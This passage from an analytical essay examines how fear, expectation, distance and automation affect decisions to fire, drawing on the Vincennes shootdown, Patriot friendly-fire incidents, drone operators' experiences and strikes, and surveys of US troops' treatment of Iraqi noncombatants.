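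The diagnosis is plausible, but the specialists made it after the event and could not test it. Fogarty also thought simpler errors were possible. The petty officer might have called out the range, which really was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. He might also have confused the two numbers on his display.

*The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, a mix-up of track numbers, the labels that computers assign to aircraft. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, a number from the frigate USS Sides. About three minutes later, a British warship's data link applied 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, so anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft. The tapes show that one operator did call it up for five seconds, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots,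 close to the 445 knots that the crew reported for the "F-14". Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out a sailor using the old number.

If the track numbers caused the confusion, more of the error was due to design and less to stress. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more broadly that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents, using the Vincennes and Patriot cases as evidence.

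The Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and two of his crew remembered recognising a routine commercial flight. This supports the view that stress and expectation misled the crew of the Vincennes. But the Sides was not in the gunfight and the airliner was not heading toward it, so its captain had less reason to fear an attack.

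### Bad information or a low threshold

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive. He wrote that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

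Crowe listed the problems that Rogers could not control. The aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was flying straight at him, gave off no revealing signals and did not answer warnings, and he had very little time. An airliner flying to Dubai would have fitted the same description. Fogarty thought its pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, so its silence was weak evidence that it was hostile.

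Crowe's view implies that the threshold for firing was so low that accurate altitude reports would not have saved the passengers, while Crist's implies that better discrimination could have saved them. Rogers's testimony that altitude was one piece of information among many does not settle which of them was right.

The crew of the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and the regional command at first passed this on as a confirmed kill. It might have stayed in the records as a success if an airliner had not gone missing on its way to Dubai. In his first public account, Crowe repeated the crew's mistaken claims that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, as the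 Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them and guides interceptors toward them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on it since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

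The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace, where mistakes are more likely. Early studies found the automatic logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because defending against Iraq's Scud missiles involved steps too fast and complex for people to control directly. Hawley thinks the war left the Army complacent.

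On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

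Several safeguards had failed together. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had little information about the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, but the soldiers still made the decision to launch.

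The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had followed their rules of engagement and their training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board of inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

After this, according to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

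An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

A third incident that spring involved a Patriot error followed by a human one. A battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot then attacked the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Nobody was hurt.

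### An accurate system that shot down friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft. If each sortie counts as one chance of a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is about 0.005 per cent. After a correction for the perfect hit rate, d′, a measure of how well a system tells targets from non-targets, is above 5, and a value of 3 is already close to perfect. This overstates the system's ability to discriminate, since most of those aircraft never looked anything like a missile.

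But two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, struck friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong targets. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The number of cases matters here as it did in the invented example of 1,000 people, but here almost all of the cases were friendly.

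The board blamed poor transponder identification, weak links between air-defence systems and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks. It wanted operators to have more control, though they may not have been ready for it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed to follow the wider air picture had "atrophied".

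### Misuse, disuse and the human veto

Psychologists had described the problem before the Patriots fired. Hawley drafted a paper in 1992 that applied existing research on automation to air defence, and he urged Army developers, without success, to be cautious about the automatic mode.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. They argued that people use a machine's advice as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence, which leads to errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine missed). In one of their simulator studies, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that their other instruments contradicted, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students with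 a highly reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than students with no aid.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out a more general theory of misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often because false alarms have destroyed trust. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who remain responsible for it.

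The Patriot crew's trust in the wrong classification of the Tornado looks like misuse. But Hawley mainly criticises the Army for trusting the system naively and not preparing its crews to supervise it, which is closer to abuse. The Vincennes case fits these categories less well. Its crew, who were frightened and busy and trusted one another, neglected good data. That resembles disuse, but they had not lost faith in Aegis.

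The two cases therefore support opposite remedies. Aboard the Vincennes, stress and expectation probably led the crew to override good data, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin later cited the case in arguing for machines without emotions. The Patriot crews accepted bad data because they trusted it, and a calmer crew with the same training and screen might well have fired too. People study these incidents because they went wrong, so neither case can show which kind of error is more common.

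The Patriot cases also show why a human veto may add little. Suppose a computer wrongly flags ten friendly aircraft as hostile. An operator with separate evidence, such as a radio call or a flight plan, might catch nine of the errors, so that only one aircraft is lost. An operator who has only the computer's classification and a minute to think will tend to be wrong whenever the computer is wrong, and the force may lose nearly all ten.

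More time would help only if it brought new information. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available throughout, and the crew needed only to glance at a display. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to wait for the aircraft to change course. But if the symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have let it destroy their radar and perhaps kill them.

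## Killing by remote-controlled drone since 2001

Unlike a Patriot crew, the crew of an American armed drone can wait for better information without risking their lives. The United States first used armed Predators over Afghanistan in 2001 and later added the larger Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the camera and the laser that guides the missile, usually sit in a cabin at an air base in the United States. They still have to decide to fire, but they may watch a person for hours first, which few infantrymen or bomber pilots can do. Drones therefore come closer than anything else in war to testing the effect of distance alone, because they remove physical presence and danger to the crew but keep the human decision and the sight of the victim.

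In June 2010, Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, according to Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010). He objected to secrecy as well as distance. He wanted the CIA to stop its strikes, but accepted that regular forces under proper oversight could carry out some if capture was impossible.

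The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued the opposite in *Moral Predators*, published the same year. If a drone can do a justified job as well as a crewed aircraft, he wrote, commanders have a duty to use it, because they should not expose a pilot to needless risk. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Jenkins, 2014) summarises the argument as treating drones as essentially no different from other weapons that protect soldiers by keeping them away from the enemy. Strawser also thought that an operator whose own life is not at stake can safely wait and look again.

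Alston's warning implies a lower threshold for shooting, whereas Strawser's argument implies a higher one, and perhaps better sensitivity if the extra time brings more information.

### What killing does to the crews

Drone crews' emotional responses to killing suggest that shooting through a screen does not feel like a game to them. For *Distance in War* (2015), Joseph Campo, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, interviewed more than 100 crew members who had killed with a Predator or Reaper. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported a negative one. Nearly a quarter had both positive and negative emotions about the same strike, most often satisfaction at helping friendly troops and regret at taking a life. All the interviewees rejected the comparison with video games.

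In Campo's interviews with drone crews, former fighter and bomber pilots reported negative emotions least often, at 10 per cent, against 37 per cent of those who had never flown a crewed aircraft or deployed to a war. This counts against the view that remote killing is what numbs people, although the kind of person who becomes a fighter pilot may explain the difference. Crews also knew they were accused of treating killing like a video game, and had strong reason to deny it to a fellow officer. Campo had no comparison group and accepts that distance may weaken reactions to killing, but his interviews make it unlikely that distance eliminates them.

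Other researchers looked for lasting symptoms. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, repeated a 2010 survey of Air Force drone crews. Psychiatric News (2013) describes a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who compared diagnoses among all the Air Force's drone pilots with those among its pilots of crewed aircraft. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, did the same for the Army's enlisted operators, many of whose drones carry cameras but no missiles.

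| Study | Drone personnel | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force survey, 2010 | 670 crew | 5% had severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD); about 20% were highly distressed | 2% of noncombatant airmen at the same base had severe PTSD symptoms |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2012 survey | 1,094 crew | 1.57% had severe PTSD symptoms; 10.72% were highly distressed | 12–17% of soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan had severe PTSD symptoms |
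| Otto and Webber, 2003–2011 | 709 pilots | No significant difference in mental health diagnoses after adjustment | 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2012–2014 | 2,856 Army operators | 34% lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis after adjustment | Other enlisted soldiers |

Before Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems, drone pilots had 60 per cent more diagnoses than the others, according to Time. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites a survey comparison that looks worse for drone operators, with 5 per cent of them at high risk of PTSD against 1 per cent of 751 pilots of crewed aircraft. Surveys and medical records may disagree because a diagnosis can ground a pilot, which gives pilots a strong reason to avoid the doctor. But fewer than half of the crews answered either Air Force survey, and those who didn't may have been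 in better or worse mental health.

Much of the distress among drone crews comes from working conditions rather than killing. The crews whom Chappelle and colleagues surveyed complained mostly about understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. But a later survey, reported in the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), found that drone personnel were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they had been involved in more events in which bystanders died, or if they felt partly responsible for such a death. Overall, 6.15 per cent met the criteria.

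*'We watched his whole life unfold. . .Then you watch the death'* (Huntington and Eckert, 2022) uses operators' trauma to dispute the idea that distance makes it easy to strike without remorse. Their trauma is good evidence about remorse but much weaker evidence about how easy it was to strike, because operators who have nightmares about a strike still carried it out. To learn about restraint, we need to know about strikes that crews refused or delayed.

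Campo found some evidence of this. Twenty-two of his interviewees described an occasion when they had orders to strike but something "did not feel right" about the target or its surroundings. They asked more questions, then recommended or demanded another course of action. All 22 believed that obeying at once would almost certainly have caused civilian casualties or other unintended damage. Another 4 per cent of the sample disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, half of them secretly.

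This is the best support for Strawser's prediction, since these crews used their time much as he expected. But nobody checked whether they were right about the people they spared, and the interviews could not show how often crews felt sure of a target that turned out to be a family. The interviews may also understate reluctance to kill, because Campo spoke only to people who had killed and so missed anyone who had avoided it altogether.

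### Fear for other people

Crews who are safe may still fear for others. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the British Reaper force, describes crews who are physically far from their targets but visually and emotionally close to them. In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (2019), Peter Lee, who interviewed the force, quotes an airman who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper. "The body's reactions are the same", the airman said, describing a dry mouth and a sick feeling. A sensor operator recalled watching a prisoner's beheading, powerless to stop it. A third man did not find it easy to take a life, but was secure in the thought that killing an insurgent might save an allied soldier.

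That last attitude seems to be common. In Campo's interviews, crews responded emotionally most often to the safety of friendly troops on the ground, whom most had never met. In *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), a post on his blog Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory argues that this attachment misleads crews. They like to say that they are 18 inches from the battle, the distance from eye to screen, rather than 7,500 miles. Gregory thinks that the video draws them into the ground troops' situation and inclines them to see almost anything nearby Afghans do as hostile.

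If Gregory is right, a drone removes only its operator's fear for himself. Waiting puts him in no danger, but if he thinks a truck is bringing gunmen toward American soldiers, he may feel that waiting risks their lives.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

The strike that critics of remote warfare cite most often began when a Predator crew in Nevada decided that 30 civilians travelling in three vehicles were insurgents rushing to attack American special forces and their Afghan allies. The special forces were operating in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) begins its account at 02:45 that night, when three transport helicopters took off from a nearby base, escorted by a gunship.

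The crew watched the vehicles for hours. At 05:31 the gunship's commander warned that he was short of fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless he was needed to fire, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Late in the operation, a command post called in a military lawyer to watch the video. Officers had an alternative plan to stop the vehicles with helicopters and find out who was inside. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* says that two attack helicopters destroyed the convoy before anyone could carry it out. Associated Press' *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* reports that the military inquiry found 23 dead and 12 wounded, while Gregory puts the deaths at 15 to 21.

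The inquiry found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers. The official summary on DVIDS, the US military's media service, credits the ground commander with patience because he let the situation develop for several hours. But he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going, and the command posts above him failed to analyse what the drone crew reported.

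This resembles the scenario fulfilment that Navy specialists suspected on the Vincennes, where the captain had less than four minutes. In Uruzgan the Americans had most of the night, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. More hours of video did not help a crew that had already decided what the video showed. Strawser's argument also requires that somebody use the time to look for evidence against the attack and have the authority to stop it. The lawyer and the plan to halt the vehicles might have provided that check, but both came too late.

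Helicopter crews near the scene fired the missiles, relying on a description relayed through Nevada. The strike therefore shows how remote observation can go wrong, but it is poor evidence that remote pilots find it easy to fire. It is also, like the Vincennes shootdown, a case people study because it went wrong.

### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, compared air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 with access to classified records. According to the public summary of his study, drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement than strikes by crewed aircraft. When strikes did cause civilian casualties, the number was about the same for both.

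Newspapers wrongly reported that drones had caused ten times as many civilian casualties. Lewis later defined an engagement as any use of force against a target, and an incident as an engagement that harms civilians, in a reply to Gregory, who published it in *Playing a blinder*. Drone attacks were therefore ten times as likely to harm at least one civilian, but when an attack of either kind harmed civilians, it harmed about the same number.

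Total harm depends on how many attacks each kind of aircraft made. Geographical Imaginations puts drones at 5 to 6 per cent of all weapon releases in that period. If drones accounted for roughly the same share of engagements, they caused a little over a third of the incidents, and crewed aircraft caused the rest despite their far lower rate.

Lewis attributes the higher rate partly to a lack of training, not to distance. In an article with Sarah Holewinski, he says that drone operators and analysts had little training in how to avoid harming civilians. More training would have taken time away from missions, and commanders wanted more missions. CNA, the research organisation that published Lewis's 2014 report on Pakistan, says more generally that precise weapons and good cameras do not protect civilians if planning and training are poor, and can fail to protect them when someone is misidentified.

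This explanation is plausible, but the public summary is too short to test it. Drones and jets may have flown different missions, and a drone crew searching alone for men planting bombs faces harder judgements than a jet pilot called to a firefight in open country. Gregory also notes that crewed aircraft often attacked targets that a drone had found. A strike like the one in Uruzgan would presumably count against the helicopters. Lewis himself warned that the tenfold figure applied to one war at one time.

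The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, claimed an even larger ratio, with drone strikes roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as attacks by crewed aircraft. But as the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) objected, the Council compared drone strikes outside recognised battlefields with crewed strikes on them. It is harder to tell who is a combatant outside those battlefields. Lewis's comparison is much better because it at least keeps to one country and one year.

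Rules can also change how many civilians are harmed when the aircraft and the distance stay the same. In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced that strikes outside active war zones would require near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates that in Pakistan this prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or two casualties per strike. A reduction is believable, but not one that large. By the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama killed fewer than one civilian each on average, so even allowing for the wounded, there were hardly two casualties per strike to prevent. CNA also found that the harm had been falling for several years. Still, an order from Washington could raise the threshold for strikes by crews thousands of miles from their victims.

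### Kherson and surrender by drone

American drone crews worked under lawyers and commanders who at least wanted to avoid civilian deaths. The war in Ukraine has shown what happens without such oversight. Since 2022 both armies have flown huge numbers of small drones, usually from a few kilometres behind the front. Some hover and drop grenades. Others, called first-person-view drones, carry an explosive charge that a pilot wearing goggles steers into the target, watching it grow larger until the picture cuts out. Each army hunts the other's pilots, so Ukraine is a worse test than Nevada of how safety affects pilots, but a better test of whether being seen up close protects a victim.

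Seeing people on camera often did not stop Russian drone operators from attacking civilians in Kherson, a city across the Dnipro River from Russian positions. The UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported in May 2025 that the operators had been attacking civilians in and around the city since July 2024 and had killed almost 150. They struck ambulances and people on foot, on bicycles and in cars. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. The cameras were central to that finding because the operators could see whom they were following, and Russian Telegram channels posted the footage. In October 2025 the commission reported the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the front, in three provinces.

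Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion in *Hunted From Above* (2025). Its researchers interviewed 36 people, including survivors and witnesses, analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military, and documented at least 45 apparently deliberate attacks.

Better discrimination in the technical sense, a higher d′, protects civilians only if the shooter wants to spare them, and the operators in Kherson did not. An operator who follows a cyclist down a residential street may already be very good at telling civilians from soldiers, and a sharper camera would only help him find more civilians to attack. The reports don't show that distance removed the operators' pity. Russian soldiers shot civilians at close range in Bucha in 2022, and the operators in Kherson may have been following orders to drive people out of the area. But the attacks do show that a clear view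 of the victim is not enough to restore restraint.

Other operators used the same view to spare people. In late 2022 "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian government programme for Russian soldiers who want to surrender, published instructions on how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023 a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to the Ukrainian drones above him that he wanted to stop fighting. The Ukrainians dropped a message telling him to follow a drone, and he walked behind it to their lines. The Wall Street Journal later interviewed him in captivity. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and remote-controlled ground vehicles, with no Ukrainian infantry present.

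These operators recognised a gesture, understood that it had changed the man's legal status, and held fire. A soldier storming the trench might have been too frightened to take the chance, so the Bakhmut surrender supports Strawser. Accepting the surrender also took some organisation. A drone that carries a bomb into its target cannot escort anyone, and its battery soon runs out, so the unit needs a second aircraft and someone to receive the prisoner. Armies also like to publicise the surrenders they accept, while nobody has counted the soldiers who raised their hands to a drone and were killed.

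### Whether drones make states readier to use force

Even if each operator became more careful, drones could lead to more killing by making governments quicker to order it. *Playing a blinder* quotes Ann Rogers, who studied Israel's 2014 war in Gaza. She writes that states are more likely to use drones because the weapons are accurate and carry little risk, and that long surveillance brings more potential targets into view. Gregory doubts that the Israeli attacks were as discriminating as Rogers assumes, but her argument does not depend on that.

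History is a poor guide to whether drones make governments more willing to strike, because we can't know what a government would have done without them. While McChrystal was cutting back air strikes in Afghanistan, the CIA was escalating its drone campaign across the border in Pakistan. The CIA may have done so because cheap, safe strikes are tempting, or because al-Qaeda's leaders were in Pakistan and the United States could not send an army after them.

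In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used survey experiments to test whether drones make using force more tempting. They described possible military operations to Americans and varied the means of attack. People were more willing to support an attack by drones than one that put ground troops at risk. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of remote control, because a crewed bomber also keeps soldiers off the ground, and the Taliban had few weapons that could reach a jet. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers, and public approval is only one influence on a president's decisions.

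In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through an international crisis, with some teams operating drones and others crewed aircraft. Drones made the players more willing to send a mission. When an adversary shot an aircraft down, teams that had lost a drone retaliated less than teams that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones may cause more confrontations but make each one less likely to escalate. The players knew that no real crew was at risk, which probably weakened the pressure he wanted to measure.

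In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved retaliatory strikes and then called them off, saying that the expected 150 deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He probably would not have said the same if Iran had killed a pilot.

The restraint depended on the drone being the target, though. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani at Baghdad airport, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Having no pilot aboard made the strike safer to carry out, but it gave Iran no reason to treat the general's death as less serious.

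## Fear, anger and revenge among ground troops, 2003 to 2014

Soldiers on foot in Iraq lacked a drone crew's safety and its hours of video. They met civilians every day on patrols, at checkpoints and during house searches, while snipers and roadside bombs killed their friends. On 19 November 2005 a bomb in the town of Haditha killed a Marine, and other Marines in his unit then killed 24 Iraqi civilians, including women and children. The following year, the US Army for the first time asked its troops in Iraq how they treated noncombatants.

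### The 2006 survey

The Army's Mental Health Advisory Team asked the questions in a regular survey, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered anonymously. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). The team's definition of mistreatment covered stealing from noncombatants, needlessly destroying or damaging their property, and needlessly hitting or kicking them.

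Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In both services, 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, according to Human Rights First's *Statement on U.S. Military Mental Health Report*. Those respondents rejected the principle of distinction outright, although agreeing with a survey statement does not show that they would shoot a noncombatant.

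Wood reports that Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told a Pentagon briefing that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and that good leadership had kept the troops from acting on it, although her own survey had just found that one in ten had acted on such feelings. General David Petraeus, who commanded the forces in Iraq, wrote to his troops that he understood their emotions when comrades died but warned them not to let those emotions lead them astray, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that experts feared more incidents like the Haditha killings as tours grew longer.

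A later study, *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013), found that aggression was the best predictor of misconduct, with a coefficient of 0.30. Witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13) came next, and PTSD added very little (0.04). These results don't prove that anger caused the misconduct, because violence can also produce anger. *The impact of reported direct and indirect killing on mental health symptoms* (2010) found that, among 2,797 soldiers back from Iraq, those who reported killing or being responsible for a killing had more problems with anger afterwards, even allowing for how much combat they had seen.

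The 10 per cent figure could be too high or too low. According to HuffPost, officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the rate for the whole force was probably lower. But Cooper, Newton and Yarvis explain in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* that the units' own mental health staff handed out the forms. Some men may not have trusted the promise of anonymity.

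The Army repeated the questions in 2007 with 2,195 soldiers and got similar answers. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) found no significant change in the share who had insulted noncombatants, needlessly damaged property or hit someone. The adjusted share who reported that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission fell from 10.0 to 7.4 per cent. The team warned that nobody had validated these questions, so the comparison between years is more meaningful than the figures themselves.

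### Killings and mistakes that the survey missed

Neither survey included a question on whether soldiers had unlawfully killed anyone. The 2007 form listed 33 combat experiences, including responsibility for the death of an enemy combatant (reported by 13.1 per cent of soldiers) and of American or allied personnel (1.8 per cent). It did not list responsibility for the death of a noncombatant.

In an earlier study, *Combat Duty in Iraq and Afghanistan, Mental Health Problems*, Hoge, Castro and colleagues (2004) asked troops from units that had led the invasion of Iraq whether they had been responsible for the death of a noncombatant. Fourteen per cent of the soldiers and 28 per cent of the Marines said they had, compared with 1 per cent of soldiers back from Afghanistan. The question did not distinguish between murders, mistakes and lawful attacks that killed bystanders. Several men in one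 squad may also have felt responsible for the same death.

The Army's surveys also missed honest mistakes. Duck of Minerva, summarising a report by a human rights clinic at Harvard, describes soldiers who shot farmers digging late at night because they assumed the men were planting bombs. A soldier who made that mistake could truthfully answer that he had never mistreated a noncombatant. The surveys measured how troops treated people they knew, or could easily have known, to be civilians. They provide much evidence about contempt and rough treatment, but no estimate of how well soldiers told civilians from combatants or how much evidence they needed before firing.

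Official records would not fill the gap, because many soldiers would not report a comrade. According to Time, 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. A later Army study puts the soldiers' figure for 2006 at 44 per cent. On either figure, a commander would have had good reason to suspect that there were more killings than were reported.

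### An experiment in ethics training

After the 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general commanding the division south of Baghdad ordered battlefield ethics training for all his soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) tested the training in one infantry brigade of about 3,500.

The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to every soldier. Soldiers took it in small groups with people they served with. Each leader had a script and clips from popular films. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers searching a village after a fight and turning on its inhabitants. The group then discussed stress, excessive force and early warning signs such as cursing at villagers or killing animals. A clip from *Black Hawk Down*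 introduced a problem of discrimination, deciding whether a child was an enemy combatant.

The brigade received the training between December 2007 and January 2008, seven to eight months into a 15-month tour. Warner and colleagues used the 397 soldiers from the brigade who had answered the 2007 survey as the "before" sample. Three to four months after the training, they picked 500 soldiers at random, and 421 of them filled in an anonymous form. Both groups described a period of about three months.

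| What soldiers reported | Before (397) | After (421) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed private property | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

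All these changes were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking. The share of soldiers who reported that their units ignored the rules of engagement fell only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.6 per cent. After the training, more than a third of soldiers still did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

Warner and colleagues also looked for predictors of mistreatment, which they defined as needless damage to property or needless hitting and kicking. In a simple comparison, soldiers with symptoms of PTSD had about four times the odds of mistreating noncombatants. That difference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for combat exposure and other differences between soldiers. Combat exposure still predicted mistreatment, with the odds rising by about 7 per cent for each additional point on a scale from 0 to 45. If that rate held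 across the whole scale, ten more points would roughly double the odds.

That analysis rests on only 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment, which is very few for a model with nine explanatory factors. Depression, for example, still nearly tripled the odds but narrowly missed statistical significance. The PTSD finding is more believable because Wilk and colleagues found much the same. The Army's 2007 survey had linked misconduct to mental health problems, but it adjusted for the hours soldiers spent outside their base and not for what happened to them there.

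If combat itself drives mistreatment, moving soldiers out of combat would remove one of its causes. Ronald Arkin later used the 2006 survey to argue for machines that feel no anger. But the brigade's results suggest that leaders can also reduce mistreatment by soldiers who remain in combat. The second sample had, if anything, seen more fighting than the first. Twenty-six per cent had fired their weapons, compared with 19 per cent of the first sample, and more had seen dead Americans.

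The study had no control group because Warner and colleagues could not withhold the training from part of the brigade, and they could not follow individuals because the forms were anonymous. Something other than the training may therefore have changed over the winter. The time soldiers had been deployed probably does not explain the improvement. In the 2007 survey, reports of misconduct rose until about the ninth month and then fell, but by that pattern the rate after 11 months should still be higher than the rate after three or four, and the brigade's rate was lower.

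Self-report is a more serious problem. Every soldier had recently heard his own leader explain which answers were right, so while some may have behaved better, others may have just learned what not to admit. The survey covered damage or blows that were "not necessary", and each soldier could leave out whatever he considered necessary. Soldiers also reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which is slightly better evidence because they had less reason to hide it, but nobody asked Iraqis how they had been treated.

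### Whether fear lowers the threshold or blurs perception

Anger can lead a soldier to hurt someone he knows is harmless. Fear is more likely to make him shoot someone he wrongly believes is dangerous, because he sees less clearly (reduced sensitivity) or demands less evidence before firing (a lower threshold).

Fear can lower an officer's threshold for shooting or blur his perception, and an invented example shows how to tell these effects apart. Suppose a calm officer shoots 95 per cent of armed suspects and 5 per cent of those who are surrendering. If fear only lowers his threshold until he shoots 10 per cent of surrendering suspects, he will also shoot more of the armed ones, about 98 per cent. If fear only blurs his perception, he may shoot the same 10 per cent of surrendering suspects but only 90 per cent of the armed ones. Surrendering suspects face the same risk in both cases, but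 the remedies differ. A better camera might help if the officer's perception is blurred, but if his threshold has dropped, he needs a reason to wait before shooting.

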